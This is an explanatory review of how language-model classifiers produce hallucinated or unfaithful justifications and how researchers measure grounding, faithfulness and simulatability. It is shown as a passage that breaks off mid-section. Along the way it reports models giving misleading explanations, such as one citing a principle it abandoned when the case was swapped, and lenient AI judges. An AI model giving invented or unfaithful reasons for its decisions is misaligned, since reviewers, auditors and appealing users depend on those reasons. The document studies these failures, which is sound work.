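# Reducing hallucinated justifications in language-model classifiers: zero-shot prompting, few-shot examples and supervised fine-tuning compared

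## How a language model classifies a text and justifies the label

Text classification is the task of sorting texts into predefined categories, for example by whether a message is spam, a claim is supported or a post breaks a forum's rules. For years, the usual tool was a program that learned from thousands of hand-labelled examples and returned only a label. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, can classify text from written instructions and add a sentence or two of reasons, called the justification. Either the label or the justification can be wrong on its own. A model may pick the right category but support it with a fact that appears nowhere in the text, or describe the text accurately but pick the wrong category.

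### Continuing a prompt

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Baptista, Stuart and Tran (2026), in *Large Language Models*, put the size of such a vocabulary in the order of ten thousand entries. The text that a user supplies is the prompt. Given the prompt, the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary to come next. A program picks one, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again on the longer text, until a token that marks the end comes up. If x is the prompt and y₁, y₂, …, yₙ are the tokens of the continuation, the probability of the whole continuation is a product:

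p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

The program can choose the most likely token at every step (greedy decoding) or draw one at random according to the probabilities. Either way, each token depends on everything before it, including the model's own earlier output, and on nothing after it. The probabilities come from training on very large collections of text, where an algorithm adjusts the model's weights (its internal numbers) to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Nothing in the procedure checks a continuation against the facts. Baptista and colleagues list the lack of any rigorous logical constraint as one of the method's main shortcomings.

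### From a continuation to a label

A language model needs very little change to work as a classifier. In *Foundations of Large Language Models*, Xiao and Zhu (2025) take a comment from a travel website, "I love the food here. It's amazing!", and add the word "I'm" at the end. If the model continues with "happy" or "glad", the comment counts as positive. A more direct method is to list the permitted labels in the prompt and tell the model to choose one. The model may still answer with a full sentence, and the program then has to extract the label. Alternatively, the program can compare the probabilities of only the permitted label words and choose the most probable one.

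For example, a shop might receive the message "My parcel came two days late and the box was dented" and want to file it as either a "delivery complaint" or a "refund request". The right label is "delivery complaint", because the customer reports a problem and asks for nothing.

In zero-shot use, the model gets instructions and the message, with no solved examples and no further training:

> Label the message "delivery complaint" or "refund request". A delivery complaint reports a problem with how or when an order arrived. A refund request asks for money back. Give the label and a one-sentence justification.
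>
> Message: My parcel came two days late and the box was dented.

In few-shot use, the prompt also contains a few solved examples before the parcel message. One might be "The courier left my order in the rain", with the label "delivery complaint" and the justification "The customer reports that the courier left the order in the rain." Another might be "Please send back my £20, the kettle is the wrong colour", with the label "refund request" and the justification "The customer asks for £20 back." The examples do not change the model's weights, so they affect only the prompts that include them. Whoever writes the examples decides whether to include justifications.

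Supervised fine-tuning changes the model's weights. The shop collects pairs of inputs and desired outputs and trains the model further to make each desired output more probable after its input. In the parcel example, the input is the instruction plus the customer's message. For justification fine-tuning, the desired output might be "Delivery complaint. The customer reports that the parcel came two days late in a dented box, and does not ask for money back." For label-only fine-tuning, it would be just "Delivery complaint".

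*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, established the current use of these terms. In that paper, few-shot meant giving as many examples as fit in the prompt, typically 10 to 100, while fine-tuning typically used thousands to hundreds of thousands. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with only an instruction, 68.0% with one example and 71.2% in the few-shot setting. The paper rated fine-tuning strongest on benchmarks, but noted that it needs a new dataset for every task and that the model may learn accidental patterns in the data. It called zero-shot use the most convenient method but sometimes "unfairly hard", because the expected form of the answer can be unclear without an example.

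That last disadvantage is now smaller, because developers routinely fine-tune their models on collections of instructions and good responses. Xiao and Zhu put a typical collection at tens or hundreds of thousands of samples, or fewer if the quality is high. So a model in zero-shot use has usually had plenty of fine-tuning, but none for the shop's two categories.

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two released models fine-tuned for safety classification in general. A developer supplies a written policy and a piece of content, and the model returns its reasoning and a classification. A game forum, for example, can write a policy on posts about cheating and later change it without retraining the model. Older classifiers are not given the policy and have to learn it indirectly from labelled examples. OpenAI acknowledges that such a classifier, trained on tens of thousands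 of good examples, can still label more accurately, and that reasoning through a policy takes time and computing power.

### Justification first or label first

When the output has two parts, one of them has to come first. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, credit the names of the two orders to Camburu and colleagues, whose *e-SNLI* (2018) tried both on a task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. With x for the input, y for the label and j for the justification, Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, describes them in steps that amount to these products:

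Explain-then-predict: p(j | x) · p(y | x, j)

Predict-then-explain: p(y | x) · p(j | x, y)

For any single joint distribution p(j, y | x) over justifications j and labels y given a message x, the label-first product p(y | x) p(j | x, y) equals the justification-first product p(j | x) p(y | x, j). For a language model, the two products generally differ, because the model assigns probabilities to strings of tokens in a given order, and a label followed by a justification is a different string from the same justification followed by the label. The same model can therefore label the same message differently depending on which part the prompt asks for first.

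In predict-then-explain, the term that produces the label does not include j, because the model fixes the label before it starts the justification. Suppose the model gives "delivery complaint" a probability of 0.7 and "refund request" 0.3 for the parcel message, then samples "refund request". It now draws the justification from p(j | x, y = "refund request"), the distribution of text that could follow a message about a late parcel and the label "refund request". It is likely to write a sentence supporting that label, such as "The customer wants their money back for damaged goods", even though the message mentions neither money nor damaged goods. The model would have produced its justification by the same step if it had sampled the correct label.

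In *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning*, Ye and Durrett (2022) measured how a justification changes depending on whether the model writes it before or after the answer. They wrote short artificial stories ("Mary hangs out with Danielle. Danielle is a student.") and asked questions such as who hangs out with a student. The prompt contained 16 solved examples, and the test set had 250 questions. Because the stories were artificial, they could use simple rules to check whether each justification was grounded in the story and consistent with the answer.

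| Model | Grounded, justification first | Grounded, answer first | Consistent, justification first | Consistent, answer first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | 77.2 | 64.0 | 47.2 | 81.2 |
| GPT-3 | 59.2 | 52.4 | 64.8 | 83.2 |
| InstructGPT | 72.8 | 51.6 | 64.8 | 95.2 |
| text-davinci-002 | 91.6 | 83.2 | 85.2 | 96.4 |

When the answer came first, all four models wrote justifications that were more consistent with the answer but less grounded in the story. With this order, 89.6% of InstructGPT's responses had either a grounded justification and a correct answer or an ungrounded justification and a wrong answer. That is roughly what one would expect if the model writes support for the answer it has already given, since there is little true material to support a wrong answer. On a harder set of questions with misleading paragraphs mixed in, however, InstructGPT's justifications were both more grounded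 (79.6% against 69.2%) and more consistent (91.2% against 82.0%) when they came before the answer. The models are also old, and each figure rests on a single choice of examples.

In explain-then-predict, the justification can influence the label, which helps only when the justification is good. If the model starts by inventing the claim "The customer wants their money back", the label "refund request" becomes more probable, and the model can choose it wrongly as a result. Siegel and colleagues observed that models spread their probability less evenly over the labels when an explanation comes first. *e-SNLI* made the label depend entirely on the explanation by training one network to write an explanation and another to choose the label from that explanation alone. This worked because a reader can usually tell from such an explanation which label its writer had in mind. A prompted model still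 has access to the input when it produces the label, so the justification may influence its choice heavily or hardly at all.

Writing the justification before the label does not reliably improve accuracy. *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) reports 92% accuracy on sentiment classification with no explanation, 88% with the label first and 85% with the explanation first. The explanations were importance scores for single words, which the paper describes as a poor fit for judging sentiment, so the result may not apply to justifications written in prose. Ye and Durrett also found that neither order was better overall.

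In chain of thought, a model generates intermediate reasoning steps before its final answer. Formally this matches explain-then-predict, with the reasoning in the place of j, but Sun notes that it was originally meant to improve answers and only later used to inform readers. Many current models produce such reasoning by default, often out of the user's sight. Even if the prompt asks for the label first, the visible label then comes after hidden reasoning r, and the full product is p(r | x) · p(y | x, r) · p(j | x, r, y). The visible justification still comes after the label and need not repeat what r contained.

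The order also limits what a justification can show. Siegel and colleagues point out that only text produced before the answer can have caused it. A justification produced afterwards played no part in the choice of label, though it may still be faithful, meaning that it correctly describes what led the model to that label.

### Scoring the labels

The simplest score for labels is accuracy, the share of labels that match a reference, usually a set of human judgements. Accuracy is misleading when one category dominates. If 90 of 100 customer messages are delivery complaints and 10 are refund requests, a program that always answers "delivery complaint" is 90% accurate but identifies none of the refund requests.

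Macro F1 and Cohen's kappa both reveal this problem. F1 combines the share of items flagged as a category that are right with the share of that category's true items that are found, and macro F1 is the plain average of F1 over the categories. The program's F1 is about 0.95 for delivery complaints and 0 for refund requests, so its macro F1 is about 0.47. Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two sets of labels after allowing for chance, with 1 for perfect agreement: (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement). Because the program always gives the same answer, its observed agreement with the reference and its chance agreement are both 90%, so its kappa is 0.

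In *Conceptual engineering using large language models*, Allen (2023) gave GPT-4 a written definition of "planet" or "woman" and an encyclopedia summary of an entity. One prompt asked for a rationale that used only the definition, and a second included that rationale and asked for "positive" or "negative". This is zero-shot explain-then-predict in two calls. Allen tested six definitions on 100 entities each, with equal numbers of positives and negatives. Measured against Wikidata, a public database, macro F1 ranged from 0.96 to 0.98 and kappa from 0.92 to 0.96.

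None of these numbers involves j. A classifier could score 0.98 on labels with an invented reason behind every one of them.

### Who relies on the justification

Allen also read the justifications for the 18 labels that disagreed with Wikidata and agreed with the model in 12 cases. For example, Wikidata listed one brown dwarf as a planet. The model's justification for rejecting this was that a brown dwarf is not a planet and that nothing in the description placed it in orbit around the Sun, as the definition required. Without the justification, the "negative" label would have been counted as an error. Allen judged that 3 of the 18 justifications contained a hallucination, but gives no such count for the 582 labels that agreed with Wikidata, which a busy reader would be unlikely to check.

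Reviewers use a classifier's justifications to decide which labels need a second look, and auditors use them to check whether the written rules produced the decisions. Someone appealing a decision, such as a user whose post was deleted, has to answer the reasons given, and cannot do so sensibly if those reasons refer to words the post never contained. In the parcel example, an employee who reads "The customer wants their money back for damaged goods" may well issue a refund without opening the message.

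A hallucinated justification is more dangerous when it is well written. Ye and Durrett worried that justifications that fit the label but not the input can deceive users into believing the answer. Sun warns that users may place unjustified confidence in a fluent explanation that does not reflect how the model reached its output. Keeping the source text visible is one safeguard. In a user study of AI-supported fact-checking in Sun's thesis, participants generally treated the underlying evidence as the most reliable information on the screen.

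## What counts as a hallucinated justification, and how it is measured

A justification can fail in several ways, and hallucination is only one of them. Researchers look for four properties:

- A justification is grounded if the input and the supplied definition support every claim in it.
- It is consistent if the given label follows from it, as a reader would judge.
- It is faithful if it reports what in fact moved the model to its label.
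- It is plausible if it convinces the people who read it.

A hallucinated justification is one that is not grounded. It asserts at least one thing that neither the input nor the definition supports.

Research on explaining AI systems usually distinguishes plausibility from faithfulness. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) defines plausibility as how convincing an explanation appears, or how close it is to human reasoning. A plausible explanation need not be correct, as the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) points out, and it need not match what the model did.

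### Four justifications for one message

The four properties come apart even on a message as simple as "My parcel came two days late and the box was dented." Given the shop's two definitions, a model might produce any of these outputs:

| Label | Justification | Grounded | Consistent | Plausible | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery complaint | The parcel came two days late in a dented box, and the customer does not ask for money back. | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if these facts drove the label |
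| Refund request | The customer asks for their money back because the parcel came late. | No | Yes | Until someone opens the message | Unknown |
| Refund request | The customer reports a late parcel and a dented box, and asks for nothing. | Yes | No | No | Unknown |
| Delivery complaint | The parcel came two days late and the box was dented. | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, if the model reacted only to the word "parcel" |

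Only the invented demand for money is a hallucination. It fits its label, and an employee who has not read the message has no reason to doubt it. It could even be faithful, if the model wrote it before the label and it influenced which label the model chose.

The justification that the customer "asks for nothing" is accurate but supports the other label. A reader can spot that fault without reading the message.

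Reading the justification in the last row does not reveal its fault. Suppose the model labels any message containing the word "parcel" as a "delivery complaint", even "Please refund my parcel". The justification cites the delay and the dent, but they played no part in the decision, so it is unfaithful. A model that did rely on them could have written the same sentence. Tests of faithfulness therefore have to change the input and see how the model responds.

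Explanations can also score well on faithfulness and still fail to convince an expert. Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026), in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, fine-tuned a small language model to predict whether the European Court of Human Rights had found a violation. They used algorithms to extract the snippets of each case that the prediction depended on. The algorithm MaRC scored 0.61 for sufficiency (the model's confidence stays high when it is given only the snippets) and 0.78 for comprehensiveness (its confidence falls when they are removed). Random snippets scored 0.25 and 0.45. But a legal expert judged that in seven of ten cases MaRC's snippets neither supported the outcome nor sufficed to reach it. With a second algorithm it was nine of ten, and many of the snippets were fragments such as "000 . 8 . on 28".

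A good justification does not guarantee a correct label either. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.4 assessed 22 freedom-of-expression cases from the same court and predicted their outcomes. Three senior law students rated from 1 to 5 how comprehensively the model had covered each step of the court's legal test. The average rating was 4.27 when the prediction was right and 4.20 when it was wrong, and the correlation between rating and correctness was 0.08 over 60 assessments. A sample of that size could miss a modest link, but accuracy still can't be used as a stand-in for the quality of the reasoning. Under two of the three prompts, the model's accuracy was 77%, the same as always answering "violation".

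### Hard cases for the definition

*On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025) gives a formal version of groundedness. Let E be the evidence that the model may use, which in the parcel example is the message and the two definitions. Let cl(E) be everything that follows from E, and K(j) the set of claims in a justification j. Then j is grounded exactly when

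K(j) ⊆ cl(E)

Checking whether a justification is grounded means comparing it only with the evidence, so a grounded justification can be false if the evidence is wrong. The paper's example is a document that wrongly gives the boiling point of water as 100°C at every altitude. An answer that repeats this figure for the summit of Everest is grounded but wrong, since the true value is near 70°C. Likewise, if the customer lied about the dent, a justification that mentions the dent is still grounded.

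A misread definition counts as a hallucination because the definition is part of E. Suppose the model writes, "The dent does not matter, because a delivery complaint is only about lateness." It describes the message accurately, but the shop's definition also covers how an order arrived. Misreadings are harder to judge when the definition is vague. If a parcel comes on the promised day but at eleven at night, people can reasonably disagree about whether that is a problem with "when" it arrived. It makes sense to call a reading hallucinated only if no reasonable reader of the definition could reach it.

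Checking only for invented facts would miss errors in how a model applies a rule to facts it reports correctly. In one case that Raina and colleagues examined, about printouts sent to a prisoner in Turkey, GPT-5.4 gave weight to a domestic court's finding that the interference was unlawful, even though Turkey's Constitutional Court had overturned that finding. The model then wrote that the facts "strongly" supported a finding of unlawfulness and moved on to the next step of the test, although unlawfulness alone would have settled the case.

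The most debatable case is a justification that relies on true outside knowledge. Suppose the model writes, "A two-day delay breaks the shop's next-day delivery promise." Even if the shop does make that promise, the justification is hallucinated by the definition used here, because neither the message nor the definitions mention the promise. *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control* argues that going beyond the evidence in the same way would produce an equally unsupported falsehood whenever the model's memory is wrong. An employee who has only the message cannot tell the true claim from the false one.

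Other tasks allow outside knowledge. A fact-checking system with a search engine may cite what it finds, so its evidence includes the search results. *MISHAP-Bench* (2026), a test of models that answer questions about audio, uses separate checking instructions for context and knowledge questions because they rely on different evidence. Anyone measuring hallucination therefore has to decide what belongs to the evidence E before counting hallucinations.

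A related fault is to start from real evidence but claim more than it supports. For example, a model might state that "the courier dropped the parcel" because the box is dented, though the dent could have other causes. *Causal Stories from Sensor Traces* (2026) examines this fault in explanations that language models write from personal sensor data, and calls it epistemic overreach.

Finally, a sound justification may come with a label that counts as wrong only because the reference label is wrong. Namazov and colleagues found many such reference errors in two older datasets of human rights cases. One dataset listed 5,263 cases as "non-violation", but only 1,143 were. Most of the rest were inadmissible applications, which the court never decided on the merits, and others were violations that a keyword search had missed. A model that correctly identified and explained one of those violations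 would be marked wrong, but its justification would still be grounded, because E does not include the reference label. Allen's brown dwarf, which Wikidata listed as a planet, is another example. An evaluator who inspects only the justifications for labels marked wrong, and assumes that they are bad, will count sound ones as hallucinations.

### Checking claims against the source

The most direct way to measure hallucination is to have a person check each justification against the source text. The checker splits the justification into separate claims, looks for support for each one in the text, and calls the justification hallucinated if any claim has none. The sound justification in the parcel example contains three claims: the parcel came two days late, the box was dented, and the customer does not ask for money back. The checker can match each of the first two to a phrase in the customer's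 message, but has to read the whole message to confirm that it never asks for a refund.

*MISHAP-Bench* follows this procedure and reports a hallucination rate over all N responses:

HR = (number of hallucinated responses / N) × 100%

Other benchmarks score smaller units. Of those listed in *Causal Stories from Sensor Traces*, FActScore checks single factual claims and FELM checks segments of text. The choice of unit can greatly change the measured hallucination rate. If ten justifications make three claims each, and three of the justifications contain one invented claim each, 30% of the justifications are hallucinated but only 10% of the claims are.

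Counting whole justifications also makes a model that writes longer ones look worse, even if each of its claims is no more likely to be unsupported. If each claim has an independent chance q of being unsupported, the chance that a justification with k claims contains at least one unsupported claim is 1 − (1 − q)^k. For q = 5%, that is 5% with one claim and about 23% with five.

Human checkers do not always agree, and the usual statistics can make their agreement look worse than it is. The law students who worked with Raina and colleagues agreed 97% of the time on whether a step of the legal test was present, but their kappa was 0.14. Nearly every answer was "yes", so chance alone would have produced agreement of about 96.5%. The same thing will happen wherever hallucinations are rare, so studies should report raw agreement as well as kappa. When the students rated how comprehensive a step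 was, their ratings were within one point of each other 87% of the time, but their agreement beyond chance was 0.09.

Judging an explanation can also require expertise. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that technical terms in a medical explanation may impress a lay reader, where a doctor would recognise flawed reasoning or invented content. They also object to scoring an explanation by its similarity to a single human one. In hate speech detection, for instance, annotators can give the same post different labels and reasons, and several of those reasons may be valid. Checking claims against the source avoids this problem because it needs no human explanation for comparison, but it is still expensive. Namazov and colleagues spent thousands of euros on expert work covering ten cases.

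Even perfect human checking says nothing about faithfulness. It also does not penalise a justification for what it leaves out.

### Checking by program

A program can easily check a justification that has a predictable form. Ye and Durrett could check justifications this way because their stories were artificial. Raina and colleagues had GPT-5.4 cite numbered paragraphs of the case facts, and a program tested whether each number existed. In every response, all of them did. The program also compared the model's citations with the court's. GPT-5.4 cited about 21 paragraphs per case and the court about 13. The model found 81% to 86% of the court-cited paragraphs it could have found, but it also cited many that the court did not.

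A perfect score on this test shows only that the cited paragraphs exist, not that they support the sentences citing them. A human reader found the analysis in some of these responses vague or shallow. Systems that require a quotation or a line number from the source have the same limitation.

In principle, a second language model can close part of this gap by testing whether the source entails each sentence. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), a survey, describes several tools that do this. One of them, HaluMap, builds a grid of source passages against generated passages and marks whether each source passage supports or contradicts each generated one. These checks again depend on a fallible rater, because the second model has the usual weaknesses of language models in that role.

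Exact checking is possible when the rules can run as a program. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) converts seven sets of rules into code, including US rules on food assistance, public housing and student aid. In one example, a family applying for public housing has assets above the limit and also owns a suitable home, either of which disqualifies it. Google's Gemma-4-12B gave only the assets as the reason for the refusal and cited the right regulation. That explanation is grounded, and the refusal follows from it. But if the family reduced its assets and reapplied, it would be refused again because of the home.

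Arunkumar therefore measured whether changing the facts that an explanation cites could reverse the decision, a property he calls recourse validity. He tested explanations from 20 models for refusals that had several reasons. Depending on the model, 74% to 97% of explanations gave a reason that the rules had produced, but the share with recourse validity ranged from 23% to 99%. For 37% of the 17,859 explanations that stated at least one true reason in full, changing the cited facts would still have left the person refused. Knowing whether a reason was true did not help predict whether acting on it could reverse the decision.

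A justification can therefore be free of hallucination and still give useless advice, which matters most for people who want to appeal or reapply. A weakness of Arunkumar's method is that it relies on a language model to list the facts each explanation cites. On a sample of 200 explanations, that model and a human annotator reached the same verdict in 95% of cases. The larger obstacle is that few classification tasks have rules that can run as code. A forum's harassment policy, for example, depends on words that a person has to interpret.

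### Language models as raters

Human checking is slow, so many researchers use an LLM judge, a language model that scores texts. Namazov and colleagues compared three open models with their legal expert. The expert had assessed 30 documents, three for each of ten cases, with snippets from two algorithms and another lawyer. The models then answered the same two questions as the expert, whether the snippets supported the outcome and whether they were enough to reach it.

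Without examples in the prompt, Llama 3.1 agreed with the expert on sufficiency at a kappa of 0.40, Mixtral at 0.22 and Gemma 2 at −0.03. The 95% interval for Llama ran from 0.05 to 0.71, or from almost no agreement to substantial agreement. On support, Llama's kappa was 0.29 and its interval included zero. The authors conclude that these models are not reliable enough for the job. A fairer conclusion would be that 30 documents are too few to tell how good Llama is, and that Gemma shows no sign of being useful. All three models date from 2024 or earlier.

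Newer judges agreed more with each other than with people. Raina and colleagues gave the law students' task to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. On comprehensiveness, agreement was 0.41 among the judges and 0.09 among the students, but each judge's scores correlated only weakly with the students' average (0.16 to 0.33). Raina and colleagues take this as evidence that the models share a bias. The weak correlations may also be partly due to the students, because their scores hardly agreed and any judge would have trouble matching the average. The students and the judges still ranked the three prompts in the same order. This suggests that LLM judges can be used to compare prompts over many cases but shouldn't be trusted on a single justification.

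LLM judges also tend to be lenient. In *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity* (2026), which covers explanations of software failures, LLM judges were a fair substitute for people on causal questions, but they passed about 90% of explanations on brevity, while people passed 58%. The failure was worse in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025), where GPT-4o marked legal exam answers written by other models. It was given the correct analysis but still overlooked many of the legal and logical weaknesses that a human committee had criticised.

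Asking judges a more precise question can make a large difference. Arunkumar asked three judges to rate 2,800 explanations from 1 to 5, first on whether the reasons were true and then on whether acting on the explanation would work. The table reports AUROC, the chance that a judge gives a higher score to a randomly chosen explanation with recourse validity than to a randomly chosen one without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

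| Judge | Rated 4 or 5 for true reasons | AUROC of the rating for true reasons | AUROC of the rating for whether acting on it would work |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 84% | 0.62 | 0.97 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 87% | 0.57 | 0.92 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 89% | 0.56 | 0.67 |

The judges approved nearly everything when asked a general question about correctness. Their ratings for truth barely predicted whether an explanation gave a real reason (AUROC 0.54 to 0.56). The ratings also failed to predict recourse, which is unsurprising because a true reason may not be enough for it.

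For the parcel message, "Which words ask for money back?" is therefore likely to be a better question than "Is this justification correct?" The judge in *MISHAP-Bench* gets similarly specific instructions, which list conditions of the form "Hallucinated if…" and include three grounded and three hallucinated examples. Even with a good question, a weak judge can still be unreliable, as Qwen3.8-27B's result shows. The only way to find out whether a judge is reliable is to compare its answers with people's or with an exact check.

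### Self-consistency checks

None of the measures so far can detect the model that reacts only to the word "parcel". For that, researchers have to test behaviour. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, proposed three checks that need nothing but the ability to send prompts to the model. Applied to the parcel message, they work like this:

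- Counterfactual: the model edits the message as little as possible so that its label would become "refund request". It might write, "My parcel came two days late and I want my money back." The explanation passes if the model, shown only the edited message, now answers "refund request".
- Feature attribution: the model lists the words without which it could not decide, perhaps "late" and "dented". A program blanks them out. The explanation passes if the model now answers "unknown".
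- Redaction: the model blanks out the decisive words itself, and the test is the same.

The second question has to go into a new session. Otherwise the model may give the expected answer only because the earlier conversation contained hints.

Madsen and colleagues ran the checks on five models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families, using four tasks that included film reviews and reading comprehension. No model gave faithful explanations throughout. The largest Llama 2 model produced faithful counterfactuals only for film reviews, and its lists of important words were faithful only on two other tasks. For film reviews, counterfactuals were the most faithful type of explanation for Llama 2, word lists for Mistral and redaction for the larger Falcon. Rewording the prompts changed little. Madsen and colleagues concluded that users should not trust such explanations in general.

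These models are now far out of date, and the checks have limits that apply to any model. A model that redacts the entire message passes, although its explanation is useless. A failure shows only that this prompt produced an unfaithful explanation, and another prompt might do better. The checks also do not cover an ordinary prose justification, such as "The customer reports a late parcel", because it contains neither an edited message nor a list of words to remove.

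Another difficulty arises when a model gives almost every input the same label. Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale*, found that several models answered "entailment" to more than 80% of questions about whether one sentence follows from another. For Mistral and Llama 2, blanking out every word of the input changed fewer than 2% of the labels. Even an accurate explanation would fail a masking test under those conditions. Fayyaz and colleagues also criticise Madsen and colleagues for testing only correctly labelled items, which can discard more than half of a dataset.

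Herrewijnen and colleagues object to testing explanations by removing words and checking whether the label changes. A model can give different answers to the same prompt, so a changed label may be noise. The label can also change for reasons unrelated to meaning, such as a missing comma. In other cases the model may fill in what was removed, and language models sometimes still predict a sentiment after every emotional word is gone. An unchanged label might therefore mean that the explanation was wrong, or that the model guessed from the remaining text.

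*On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023) raises a more basic objection. Such tests use only a model's outputs, so they measure whether those outputs are consistent with one another. The outputs could be consistent even if the model's explanations don't describe the process inside it. The same applies to tests that plant a misleading cue in the prompt or cut a chain of thought short.

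How faithful a justification appears also depends on the test. Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, ranked free-text explanations with two faithfulness measures, one of them based on Madsen and colleagues' work. The measures could differ substantially in which explanations they ranked as most faithful. A claim that a method makes justifications "more faithful" therefore means little unless it specifies the measure.

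### Predicting the model's other labels

Simulatability measures whether a justification helps someone predict what the model will do with similar inputs, as it should if it really describes how the model decides. It works with justifications written in ordinary prose. Suppose the model labels the parcel message "delivery complaint" because the customer "reports a late, dented parcel and does not ask for money back". A reader would then expect "My parcel came late and I want my money back" to get the label "refund request". If the model reacts only to the word "parcel", it will answer "delivery complaint" again, and the justification will have misled the reader.

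Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, turned this idea into a score. Their procedure has four steps:

1. A model answers a question and explains its answer.
2. The researchers choose a second question that differs slightly from the first.
3. Another language model, the predictor, sees the first question and answer and guesses how the model will answer the second question. It guesses once without the explanation and once with it.
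4. The model answers the second question, which shows whether each guess was right.

The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanations deliver:

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictor is right 80% of the time without explanations and 86% with them, the gain is 6 points out of a possible 20, for a score of 30%. A score of 0 means the explanations did not help, and a negative score means they made the predictor less accurate.

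Earlier studies often created the second question by inserting random words or asking a language model for a variation, which could produce odd inputs. Mayne and colleagues used real records instead. Their seven datasets covered topics such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. The two records in a pair differed in at most two features, such as a patient's age. They tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs, with five predictors, and varied whether the answer or the explanation came first.

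Explanations helped for every model. The normalised gain ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%, which corresponds to 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points of accuracy. The gain also varied by subject, from 6.0% on moral dilemmas to 42.8% on diabetes. Larger models did better within two open families, but the proprietary models showed no clear trend.

Roughly 5% to 15% of explanations, depending on the model, were "highly misleading", meaning that all five predictors guessed wrong after reading them. In one dilemma, going straight would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight and cited a principle of not taking active measures, but it swerved when the researchers swapped the men and women.

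Mayne and colleagues conclude that these explanations are imperfect but contain real information about how models decide, and that people should not discard them. Their evidence supports this claim about explanations on average, which they say may not be enough where safety depends on the worst case. They also say that nobody knows whether the result holds when a model has an incentive to hide its reasoning.

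A further experiment replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. These explanations produced gains of 28.0% to 33.2%, 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points below the gains from the model's own. The paper takes this difference as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. But the difference is small, so most of the benefit came from information that any capable model could have supplied by working out why someone might give that answer.

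Other studies show how much the score depends on the set-up. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, found that explanations helped both human participants and LLM judges predict a model's answers to yes/no questions. But a weaker judge gained about 30 percentage points in accuracy and a stronger one only about 15, because the stronger judge already predicted well without explanations. Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, found that explanations helped people predict news summaries but left much room for improvement on medical suggestions. They suspect that the method suits skill-based tasks better than knowledge-based ones. A predictor may also ignore the explanation and rely on its own knowledge, as Madsen and colleagues had already pointed out.

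The main weakness of simulatability as a measure of hallucination is that it does not test groundedness. For example, a model might label every message about a damaged box "refund request" and explain each time that "the customer wants their money back for the damage". The explanation is invented, but a predictor who reads it will correctly expect the next message about a damaged box to get the same label, so the hallucination would improve the model's score.

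### When a model scores better by saying less

A hallucination rate counts false or unsupported claims, so a model can lower its rate by making fewer claims. For the parcel message, the justification "This message fits the definition of a delivery complaint" is very hard to fault but tells the reader almost nothing.

Fazli, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *Does Playing it Safe Count as Faithfulness?*, found this pattern in models that describe images. They tested six methods for reducing hallucination on three models, recording how often each model mentioned objects that were not in the picture and how many of the real objects it mentioned. Methods that led a model to invent fewer objects usually led it to mention fewer real ones as well, with a correlation between the two measures of 0.73 on one benchmark and 0.70 on another. Fazli and colleagues call this risk suppression. The trade-off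 is not inevitable, since two of the six methods reduced hallucination on the first benchmark without reducing the number of real objects mentioned.

On a broader test of image understanding, the methods had inconsistent effects and often made results worse. Of 18 combinations of method and model dimension tested for fine-grained perception, only two improved by more than one point.

 These were small models, and images are not customer messages, so the size of the effect may not carry over to written justifications.

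A model can lower its hallucination rate by making fewer claims, so anyone who reports a lower rate should also report how much information the justifications still contain, for example the average number of claims or the share of decisive facts mentioned. Asking for more complete justifications can also make them less relevant. When Arunkumar asked models to name every rule behind a refusal, the 11 small open models cited 4.6 facts on average, up from 3.3, and more of their explanations gave recourse. For ten of the 11, however, a smaller share of the cited facts had anything to do with the refusal.

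## Zero-shot classification and the errors in its justifications

Allen built the "planet" and "woman" classifier for conceptual engineering, the branch of philosophy concerned with designing and revising concepts. Someone who proposes a new definition of "planet" can use the classifier to see which objects would count as planets under it. In *Carnap's Robot Redux*, Allen traces the idea to a thought experiment that the philosopher Rudolf Carnap published in 1955, in which an investigator gives a robot a definition and a description of an individual, then asks whether the definition covers that individual.

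### The two prompts

The first prompt contains the concept's name and definition, and the entity's name and Wikipedia summary. It tells the model to use only the definition and to "provide an argument for the assertion that" the entity is, for example, a planet. The second prompt adds this argument and asks for the label. If the model lacks the information to be sure, it must answer "negative".

Allen describes the first step as arguing for or against membership, but the prompt asks only for an argument in favour. For the parcel message, it would ask for an argument that the message is a refund request. Nothing in the message supports that, so a model that follows the prompt has to overinterpret the message or invent evidence, perhaps by reading the dent as an implied demand for money. The second prompt tells the model to use that argument when it chooses the label.

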